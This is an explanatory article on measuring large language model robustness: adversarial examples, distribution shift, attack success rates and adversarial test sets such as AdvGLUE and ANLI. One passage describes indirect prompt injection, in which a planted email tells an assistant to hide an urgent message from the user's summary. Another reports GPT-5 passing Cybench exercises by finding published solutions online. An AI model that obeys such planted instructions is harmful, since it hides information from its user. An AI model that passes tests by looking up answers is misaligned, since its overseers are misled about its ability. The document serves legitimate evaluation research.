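# Robustness of large language models to hard and adversarial inputs, and what it adds to their usefulness in practice

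## What robustness means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Its *robustness* is how well it maintains its performance when inputs or conditions are unusual, such as a question full of typing errors, a medical record in an unfamiliar layout, or a web page in which someone has hidden instructions. Newer models often score higher on inputs like these, and people who build on them have reason to find out how much the higher scores matter in practice.

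That interest raises three questions. Do newer models handle hard and adversarial inputs better, or only the published tests? Does the improvement hold when models also use tools, such as those for sending emails and editing files? And does it make the models more useful to the people who work with them? A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next, so it matters what each study measured.

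### Four kinds of difficult input

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone made or chose to cause a model to fail. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a mild example in which ChatGPT had to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. One was "What is the best thing in Hong Kong?" and the other asked for the best things in "Hog Kong". ChatGPT answered that they were not equivalent.

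An adversarial example is defined by the intent to cause an error. Goodfellow, who coined the term, points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the attacker need not succeed. If only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and there would be nothing to measure. The change to the input need not be small either. Much of the older research assumed a slight change to an input that the model already handled correctly, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticises that assumption as a poor match for real security problems. Usage still varies, and the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies the term only to modified inputs that do cause an error.

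A *hard example* is difficult in itself, with nobody trying to mislead the model. For instance, a weak model will probably give the wrong answer to "How many whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 and contain no digit 7?"

An *adversarially filtered test set* consists of items that one earlier model got wrong. For example, an item might ask what is too small in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small". The item stays in the set only if the earlier model answered "the trophy" instead of "the suitcase". Nobody wrote the sentence to deceive, and most people find it easy. The difficulty is relative to the model used for filtering. That model scores zero on the set by construction, so almost any other model will beat it, even one that is no better in general.

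A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which developers trained or first tested a model and the data on which it is now used. An example is a program that learned to recognise opinions from reviews of kitchen appliances and is then used on hotel reviews, such as "The room was quiet but the lift never came." It is hard to tell which data is new to a large language model, because outsiders rarely know what its training text contained. Wang and colleagues chose product reviews and medical cases released in 2022, after the period that ChatGPT's training text reportedly covered. They conceded that both subjects are common online and that the data might not have been new to the model at all.

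### Why one kind of failure need not predict another

The mathematics already gives a reason to expect these failures to come apart. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for the right answer and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the formulation that Wang and colleagues use, the two quantities to keep small are:

adversarial loss = average, over items (*x*, *y*), of the largest ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) with |δ| ≤ ε

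shift loss = average, over data sources *e*, of the average ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) for items from *e*

The adversarial loss uses the worst alteration δ within a permitted size ε, while the shift loss uses an average. Suppose a model answers every unaltered sentence correctly, each sentence allows 100 one-letter changes, and the model fails on exactly one of the 100. Its accuracy is 99% under random one-letter typing errors, but zero against an attacker who finds the change that makes it fail.

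Hard examples also test a model's ability, which is distinct from its resistance to noisy or adversarial input. A model may lack the arithmetic for the counting question above and still read misspelled text without trouble, while a model that solves the question may obey an instruction hidden in a web page. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats robustness as a collection of related capabilities. The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, separates some of them, placing resilience to errors and faults under robustness and protection against adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

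There is also some direct evidence, though not much, on how the two kinds of robustness relate. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested three openly available models on both kinds, using methods meant to improve one of them. In one method, the model checks its input for noise and rewrites it before answering. This cut Llama2-13b's accuracy on sentiment questions with adversarially altered prompts from 77% to 58%, but raised its accuracy on unfamiliar product reviews from 76% to 81%. For the larger Mixtral, both scores rose. Across all the tests, the relation between the two kinds of robustness was roughly neutral for the smallest model, negative for Llama2-13b and positive for Mixtral. Each of these relations rests on a handful of points from four benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues say that poor results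 on a single benchmark strongly influenced the negative one. The two kinds can therefore move in opposite directions, but we can't tell from this study how often they do so in current models.

### What a tool-using system does

NIST's glossary defines an agent as software that interacts with its environment, receives information and takes self-directed actions toward an externally set goal. A *tool-using system* is an agent built around a language model, and it works in a cycle. Suppose a user writes "Move my dentist appointment to next week." The model reads the request, chooses a calendar search from a list of tools, and fills in the word "dentist" and a range of dates as the search's arguments. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, runs the search and returns the result as text. The model reads that text and acts again, for example by calling a second tool to change the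 appointment or by sending the user a question about which of two dentists they mean. The cycle repeats until the model writes its final answer.

Robustness on single questions may not carry over to tasks with many steps, partly because mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 98% chance of success, independently of the others, and the system never repairs a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 67% of the time. Some of those mistakes will not be caused by an attacker. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish three other causes: tools that time out or return errors, changes in the environment such as a new date format, and different wordings of the same request.

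The other reason is that outsiders can use the cycle to influence what the system does. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that such systems generally combine trusted instructions and outside data into one input. Anyone who controls some of that data can therefore plant instructions in it, an attack known as *indirect prompt injection*. In a scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, nothing in the summary shows the user that a message is missing.

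### Accuracy before and after

*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary, unaltered items that a model gets right, and *robust accuracy* is the share of altered or adversarial items it gets right. Researchers commonly compare the two by subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy, which gives the drop in percentage points, or by dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy, which gives a ratio. Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio for tool-using systems and cap it at 1, so that a system that does better under altered conditions gets no extra credit.

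The choice can change who looks better. Two invented models show how:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Absolute drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 51% | 9 points | 0.85 |
| Newer model | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 0.80 |

The older model is more robust by both drop and ratio, but the newer one is more useful for processing altered items because it gets 72% of them right, compared with 51% for the older model. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% before and after any alteration, so it has a perfect ratio despite being useless. This matters in practice because Wang and colleagues found that most of the models they compared with ChatGPT did only slightly better than guessing on adversarial items. Researchers who study distribution shift correct for clean accuracy by measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy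 on shifted data exceeds what its clean accuracy would predict.

Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. If an alteration turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. The formal definition of robustness in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by including a measure of the distance between the results on the original and altered inputs. It adds this distance to the losses on both sets of inputs, with adjustable weights, and uses the worst alteration from a permitted set.

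### Three meanings of attack success rate

Researchers usually measure robustness to attacks by the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that work. They define this rate in at least three ways, which can give results that differ by a factor of twenty on the same data.

Suppose a test has 20 scenarios, each of which pairs a user's task with something an attacker wants to happen instead. Attackers make 1,000 attempts, and 10 succeed, all in 4 of the scenarios. The attack success rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%, when counted per attempt, and 4 out of 20, or 20%, when counted per scenario (or per item, in a test made of questions). The per-scenario rate depends on how many attempts the attackers make, so a careful tester fixes that number and reports the share of scenarios with *at least one success in k attempts*. If the attackers spread their attempts evenly, each scenario gets 50, and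 the rate for *k* = 50 is 20%. If only one scenario had a success within its first ten attempts, the rate for *k* = 10 is 5%.

Which attack success rate to use depends on the attacker a defender expects. The per-attempt rate suits a single careless try, while the rate over *k* attempts suits a patient attacker. CAISI measured the same five attacks both ways and found an average success rate of 57% for one attempt and 80% over 25.

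An attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could try an attack, look at the response, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Published figures also do not always match their stated definitions. Wang and colleagues define attack success rate over the items that a model first answered correctly, but their figure of 39.9% for ChatGPT on film reviews corresponds to 59 errors among all 148 items, so it equals 100% minus robust accuracy.

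Mixing the meanings leads to bad conclusions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap may come more from how successes were counted than from the method. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

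Somebody, or more often some program, also has to judge whether an attack worked. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Take two systems with the same true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30 on one system, its measured rate is 60%. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, its measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer, and it isn't.

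### What makes a model useful

A system is useful in someone's work to the extent that it finishes tasks, saves time, leaves few errors for a person to catch, and avoids harm. A test score is relevant to all four but does not determine any of them.

Two systems with the same accuracy can save different amounts of work, depending on whether their failures are predictable. Suppose a clerk has 100 invoices, each of which takes ten minutes to process by hand. One system gets 90 right and always fails on the ten handwritten ones, so the clerk processes only those, which takes 100 minutes. Another system also gets 90 right, but its ten failures could be anywhere. The clerk has to check every invoice, at three minutes each, and redo the ten bad ones, which takes 400 minutes in total. Rabanser and colleagues make the same criticism of average success rates in general, and add that such rates count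 a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files.

Attack success rates have this defect as well. CAISI's average of 57% covers five attacks, including one that sends an innocuous email to a stranger and one that downloads and runs a malicious program. A low rate can even be a bad sign, since an assistant that declines to open any email is safe from attacks by email but can't help its user with email.

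A benchmark score sometimes does not reflect the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. CAISI reviewed records of AI agents attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed by finding a published solution online. These passes are little evidence of how the model would handle a problem with no published solution, though looking one up may be a sensible way to get a job done.

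Fixed test sets and comparisons of many models can show whether newer models score higher on difficult inputs, and controlled experiments can show what causes the gain. Tests under faults or attack can show whether the gain persists when models use tools. Other measurements can show what users give up in exchange for protection. Records and trials from real use can show whether work improves, but they seldom isolate robustness as the reason.

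## Comparisons of many image classifiers

Much of what researchers know about separating robustness from general ability comes from studies of image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "payphone" to a picture. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Most were hardly more robust than their accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict. The study matters for language models because it supplied a way to calculate this expected robustness, and other researchers have since applied the method to text.

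All the classifiers sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They included 78 standard models, 86 that developers had tried to make robust, and 30 trained on far more data. Taori and colleagues tested them on two kinds of distribution shift. In a *synthetic* shift, someone alters existing pictures, such as by adding blur, artificial fog or a small adversarial change. In a *natural* shift, the pictures are unaltered but come from a different source. ImageNetV2, for example, contains new photographs gathered by repeating the original collection procedure. People label these about as accurately as the old ones, so a drop in a classifier's score reflects a weakness in the classifier.

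### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues give an example of two models. Model A gets 80% of ordinary pictures right and 75% of shifted ones. Model B gets 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on shifted pictures, but its accuracy drops 14 points from ordinary to shifted pictures, while A's drops only 5.

Effective robustness takes account of the difference in clean accuracy. Let acc₁ be a model's clean accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted pictures. Let β(*x*) be the shifted accuracy that a standard model with clean accuracy *x* typically reaches. The effective robustness of a model *f* is then:

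ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

The baseline β comes from a straight line fitted to the standard models, with both accuracies converted to logits. The logit of an accuracy *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but a straight line in plain percentages would eventually pass it. Logits also give more weight to gains near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and is about 18 times as large a step on the logit scale as going from 50% to 51%.

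The example has no baseline, so suppose the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right. Model A's odds on ordinary pictures are 4 to 1, so the baseline predicts 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy, after the shift. A's effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points. Model B's odds on ordinary pictures are 9 to 1, so the baseline predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%, and B's effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

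A high ρ does not make a model useful, because a model can earn it by getting worse on ordinary pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, which compares a model *f*′ that has had some protective treatment with the same model *f* before it:

τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

If a developer turned model B into model A with a new training method, ρ would rise by 14 points, but τ would be 75 − 76 = −1. The developer could truthfully call model A more robust, even though it would give users slightly more wrong answers than model B on shifted pictures and many more on ordinary ones.

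### What the classifiers did

Every standard model did worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but models with higher accuracy on ImageNet also had higher accuracy on ImageNetV2. The line through the standard models had an *r*² of 1.00 after rounding, so ImageNet accuracy accounted for practically all the variation in their ImageNetV2 accuracy. The fit was nearly as good for ObjectNet (0.95), which shows objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, and looser for one set of video frames (0.83).

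More accurate classifiers handled unfamiliar photographs better, and by a predictable amount, which is fairly good news for someone who just wants pictures labelled. Most methods meant to increase robustness added little or nothing on natural shifts beyond what a classifier's accuracy on standard tests already predicted.

More training data sometimes helped. Among the more accurate models, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5, and one trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had 1.1. The accuracy of that last model dropped by 7.5 points instead of 8.6. Another model trained on the Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23. The amount of data alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, because when Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets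 of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

*Adversarial training*, or training a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them, shows why the second measure is needed. One video test counted a classifier as right only if it correctly labelled a frame and all its near neighbours (up to 20). Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But among variants of ResNet-50, a widely used design, where a direct before-and-after comparison is possible, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. The adversarially trained variants were steadier from frame to frame than their clean accuracy predicted, but still got fewer videos right than the plain model. There were exceptions, such as one adversarially trained model that gained 22.7 points of ρ and 5.7 of τ on a set of paintings, sculptures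 and other renditions of objects.

Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of robustness to other changes. Its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. One classifier trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point when testers altered the saturation, while an ordinary model lost 12. But it did little better than the ordinary model on the video test, losing 18 points against 19.

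*CNS-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern. Larger models lost less accuracy under shift, but their higher clean accuracy explained the advantage. With clean accuracy held fixed, model size had a mild negative correlation with accuracy under shift (−0.36) in the family of models examined.

### A test set filtered against one model

ImageNet-A is a natural shift made up only of labelled web pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. When Taori and colleagues plotted the classifiers' scores on it against their clean accuracy, the trend bent sharply at ResNet-50's clean accuracy. Models with lower clean accuracy scored close to chance. Above the bend, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

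The filter itself can produce a bend like this. Suppose an older model gets 90 of 100 pictures right, and the filtered set consists of the other 10. If a newer model gets the same 90 right plus 2 more, its accuracy is higher than the older model's by 2 percentage points on the full set and by 20 on the filtered set. In general, if the older model's accuracy is *a*, the filter multiplies such a gain by 1/(1 − *a*).

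A third model also gets 90 right but misses 4 that the older model got right, so it scores 40% on the filtered set without being more accurate overall. In practice, the weaker classifiers scored near chance, presumably because they shared most of ResNet-50's mistakes and made others.

A single baseline fitted to the weaker models would predict scores near zero for the stronger ones, so nearly every model better than ResNet-50 would appear to have very high effective robustness. Taori and colleagues instead fitted separate lines on the two sides of the bend, and by that measure the protective methods made little difference.

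The same thing has happened with language. SWAG is an adversarially filtered test of common sense, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a situation. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. BERT was a real advance, but because SWAG was built around older models' failures, the 27-point gain is weak evidence of how large the advance was, and weaker evidence of whether BERT was hard to mislead. This caution also applies to AdvGLUE and ANLI, two adversarial language test sets whose makers selected items that fooled earlier models. Better evidence of robustness would be a newer model beating others that are equally accurate on ordinary questions, or doing well on items chosen to fool it.

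### Why the accuracies line up, and when they don't

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the straight lines also appear outside ImageNet, using more than 3,000 trained models. These included old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar ones. For 1,060 models that classify small pictures, accuracy on a re-collected test set followed clean accuracy with an *R*² of 0.997. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The pattern also held for satellite photographs from later years (*R*² = 0.984).

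The relation failed badly on tissue samples. Models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. A hospital choosing between those models would have learned almost nothing from their clean accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the relation, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse under a shift.

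Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why lines appear. Each item is a list of *d* numbers. Items of two classes cluster around opposite points, μ and −μ, with random noise of size σ. A classifier separates the classes by how far an item lies along a direction θ of length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Now shift the data. The centre μ moves to *a*μ + *b*Δ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise grows or shrinks to *c*σ. Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy gives

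Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (*a*/*c*) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (*b*/(*c*σ)) × (θ·Δ)

The first term is a straight line, the same for every classifier. Φ⁻¹ stretches the ends of the scale much as the logit does. The second term depends on how closely the classifier's direction matches the direction of the shift. With many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so θ·Δ is typically around 1/√*d*. For *d* = 100,000 that is about 0.003, so all the classifiers fall close to the line.

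An attacker who knows the classifier can choose Δ to point exactly opposite to θ. This makes θ·Δ equal to −1, about 300 times its typical size when Δ is random. The second term can then be much larger than the first, so two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can perform very differently under attack. This model is far simpler than real pictures or text, but it shows why a steady relation under natural shifts need not hold for adversarial inputs.

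It also allows a model to score above the line legitimately. If the training data contains information about Δ, θ is no longer unrelated to the shift. This turned out to be important for the next generation of systems.

### CLIP and its training data

CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, seemed to be an exception to the pattern. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but the CLIP models lost about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated five possible reasons, including the use of language and the size of the training set.

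Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo site Flickr. They then trained one model on the pictures with their text and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The model trained with text was no more robust. In a second experiment, they replaced the captions in a web collection with category labels and could match CLIP-style training without any language model. They concluded that the diversity of the training pictures was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that language helped only indirectly, by making it easy to use pictures nobody had labelled.

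Diverse training data might teach a model something general about objects, or it might simply include the kind of picture that the test treats as new. To tell these apart, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP still did well. But removing near-copies of the test sketches leaves plenty of other sketches in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and trained programs to tell photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings. Using these programs, they found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million pictures left after the 2023 pruning were renditions.

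They also used the programs to assemble a training set of 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained only on these did markedly worse on renditions, so much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from having seen those styles in training.

Effective robustness is measured relative to ImageNet accuracy, which is less suitable for CLIP than for models trained on ImageNet, because CLIP was not trained on it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) uses several reference test sets together, so the baseline is a plane instead of a line. By this measure, CLIP models used without further training show no gain in effective robustness.

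CLIP's accuracy on sketches helps a user whose sketches resemble those on the web, whatever its cause. The cause matters to a user whose inputs are rare on the web, such as scans from a new medical instrument, because good scores on sketches are then much weaker evidence that CLIP will perform well.

### The same relation in language models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is the closest counterpart for text. It compares more than 350 models, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the reference and 15 other question sets as the shifted data. The sources of those sets range from Amazon reviews to medical articles. Most models fine-tuned (trained further) on SQuAD fell on one line relating their scores on SQuAD to their scores on the shifted sets. Size and architecture made little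 difference to effective robustness, and neither did two training methods designed to increase it.

Models that answered without fine-tuning, either from the question and passage alone or after reading a few worked examples in the prompt, lay well above the line. Answering without fine-tuning is closer to how most people now use language models. However, the best fine-tuned model did about as well on the 15 shifted sets as the best model using worked examples, and it was more than 10 points better on SQuAD. The model using worked examples had more effective robustness, but a user with shifted questions would have gained nothing by choosing it.

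A language model can evidently cope with a change in the source of its data and still fail on items written to be difficult. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned and tested 19 language models on common combinations of training and test data. In 14 combinations the shift was no longer much of a test, since at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted set. But on the hardest part of ANLI, a set written to be difficult, the best of the accurate models scored only 49.6%.

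In pretraining, the data again seems to matter most. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 language model checkpoints by loss instead of accuracy. Models trained on the same text to the same loss also had similar losses on common benchmarks, even if their architectures were very different. Changing the training text moved the whole curve relating training loss to benchmark loss. Larger models stayed on the same curve, though they can reach a better point on it by achieving a lower training loss. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) also finds that loss on familiar data predicts loss on unfamiliar data, and does so better than measures of the model's internal geometry.

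The results so far resemble those for images, but the resemblance is weaker on whether a model that beats expectations on one shifted test will beat them on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At several points during training, they measured accuracy on seven shifted test sets and subtracted the accuracy predicted from the familiar set. They then checked whether the remainders for different test sets rose and fell together.

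There was no general pattern: results on the same two test sets could be positively related in one model and negatively related in another, and larger models were no more consistent. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one shifted set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment covers a single task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may behave differently. The results are still a good reason to distrust any claim of robustness based on one test set.

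Clean accuracy can also mislead, because some models have already trained for the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a mathematical language model with versions that other developers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model on the type of task, first with one solved example and then with the test questions but not their answers, rewarding each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The gap almost vanished, although one group of models, trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage.

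Wang and Heckel's result complicates any calculation of robustness, although they were not studying it. If practice raises a model's score on the ordinary test from 70% to 90% but leaves its score on a shifted test at 65%, the model will seem much more fragile than before. If the practice suits the shifted test instead, the model will seem more robust. Its underlying ability may not have changed in either case.

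## Fixed adversarial test sets for language models

AdvGLUE and ANLI consist of items that fooled the language models of 2019 to 2021, and the items have not changed since. Newer models score much higher on both sets, partly because they are better at the underlying tasks and probably partly because the attacks were designed to fool older, quite different models.

### Building AdvGLUE and ANLI

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) starts from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question.

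Wang and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to these tasks. Some methods swap words for synonyms or misspellings, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others rearrange a sentence or add a distraction, such as a random web address. The set also includes items that people had written for earlier projects. Automatic attacks need a target model, because they search for changes that make it give a wrong answer. The targets were BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models. The team kept an altered item only if all three targets got it wrong, and discarded word-level changes that affected more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining item, which stayed in the set if at least four chose the original answer.

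The human check matters because automatic attacks often change the right answer. For example, a program might replace "funny" with "strange" in "a funny film", making the review no longer clearly positive. *Adversarial GLUE* reports that around 90% of the generated items either changed the meaning or misled people too, but its detailed breakdown gives a lower figure. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the items for failing to fool the other models or for changing too many words. The human check then removed roughly half or more of the rest, so a test that skips this check would still contain many bad items.

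The finished test set has 4,978 items with hidden answers, and a much smaller development set is public. In 2021 the best model on AdvGLUE, DeBERTa, averaged 60.9%, compared with 92.7% on ordinary GLUE. BERT averaged 33.7%, worse than guessing, as expected, since the filter kept only items that fooled a BERT model. But ELECTRA, which the attacks had not targeted, had the highest GLUE score (93.2%) and only 41.7% on AdvGLUE, so the attacks also transferred to other models.

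In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write the attacks for ANLI. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. In an example from Meta AI (2020), the passage says that Socrates is a man and that men are mortal. "Socrates is mortal" follows from the passage, "Socrates is immortal" contradicts it, and "Socrates is a philosopher" does neither.

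Paid online workers received a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a statement that the model would get wrong. They saw the model's response after each try, and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the statements that had fooled the model. For example, one passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither", meaning that the statement neither follows from the passage nor contradicts it.

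The workers attacked a BERT model in the first round and RoBERTa models in the second and third. Before each of these later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained the RoBERTa models on data that included the new items from the previous round. The share of statements that fooled the model and passed the human check was 18.3% in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which also used more varied passages. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

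The filtering effect is visible in the scores. RoBERTa without ANLI training got 47.6% on the round aimed at BERT, but only 25.4% and 22.1% on the rounds aimed at RoBERTa models, below the 33% expected from guessing. BERT, a weaker model on ordinary questions, did slightly better on those two rounds (28.9% and 28.8%).

### ChatGPT in February 2023

Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT with nine other models on nine tasks. They report 2,089 items in total, but the sizes they list add up to 2,237. Two of their sets have 148 items each, which matches the difference. Six tasks were adversarial classification: the five from AdvGLUE's public set and the third round of ANLI. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate on all six.

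Its errors were still frequent, and many of its leads were small for the number of items. If a model's error rate on *n* items is *p*, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 7.9 points for ChatGPT on the 148 SST-2 items. For the gap between two models, the two variances add up:

margin = 1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*)

| Task | Items | ChatGPT's errors | Next lowest | Lead in points | Margin in points |
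|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 39.9% | 40.5% (Flan-T5) | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| QQP | 78 | 18.0% | 28.2% (text-davinci-002) | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| MNLI | 121 | 32.2% | 44.6% (text-davinci-003) | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 148 | 34.5% | 38.5% (text-davinci-003) | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| RTE | 81 | 24.7% | 34.6% (text-davinci-003) | 9.9 | 14.0 |
| ANLI | 1,200 | 55.3% | 57.7% (BART) | 2.4 | 4.0 |

On SST-2, ChatGPT beat Flan-T5 by a single item. Its lead there over text-davinci-003, a closely related OpenAI model with a 44.6% error rate, is also within the margin of error, but its lead on QQP (error rates of 18.0% against 55.1%) exceeds it. These margins of error treat the two models' mistakes as independent. Since both models answered the same items, the true margins may be smaller, but calculating them would require item-by-item answers.

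Across the five AdvGLUE tasks combined, ChatGPT made 183 errors on 576 items (31.8%) and text-davinci-003 made 248 (43.1%), a lead of 11.3 points for ChatGPT with a margin of error of 5.6. Leaving out QQP cuts the lead to 7.2 points, with a margin of error of 6.0. So ChatGPT was probably better than its closest rival on these items, even though most of the individual comparisons are inconclusive.

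Some of the other models in the comparison probably gave the same label to every item in a task. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical scores in seven of the eight columns of results, which is unlikely to be a coincidence for two such different models. Flan-T5 also has the same scores as these two on QQP, QNLI and RTE. Outscoring a model that always gives the same answer shows an ability to follow the instructions, but it is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

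The larger gap in the study is that Wang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy, so readers cannot calculate a drop, a ratio or effective robustness from the results. ChatGPT may have been more robust than text-davinci-003 to adversarial inputs, or it may have been better at classifying film reviews in general.

ChatGPT did not lead on every test. It scored below text-davinci-003 when translating 30 adversarial sentences into Chinese, and on product reviews it tied with DeBERTa, a model a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's reported size.

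### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and newer attacks

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did measure clean accuracy, by running the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on matching unaltered items as well as AdvGLUE's hidden test set. (Boxin Wang led this project and AdvGLUE, while Jindong Wang led the study of ChatGPT.) Boxin Wang's team also made new attacks, called AdvGLUE++, against the small open models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna.

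| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on AdvGLUE | Drop in points | Accuracy on the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 92.7% | 65.8% | 26.9 | not given |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 67.4% | 11.8 | 49.2% to 59.7% |
| GPT-4 | 87.6% | 78.2% | 9.4 | 55.6% to 63.3% |

GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as the best earlier model on altered items, despite being 14 points worse on ordinary ones, so the alterations affected its accuracy less. But the alterations had been chosen because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa, which gives a different kind of model an advantage.

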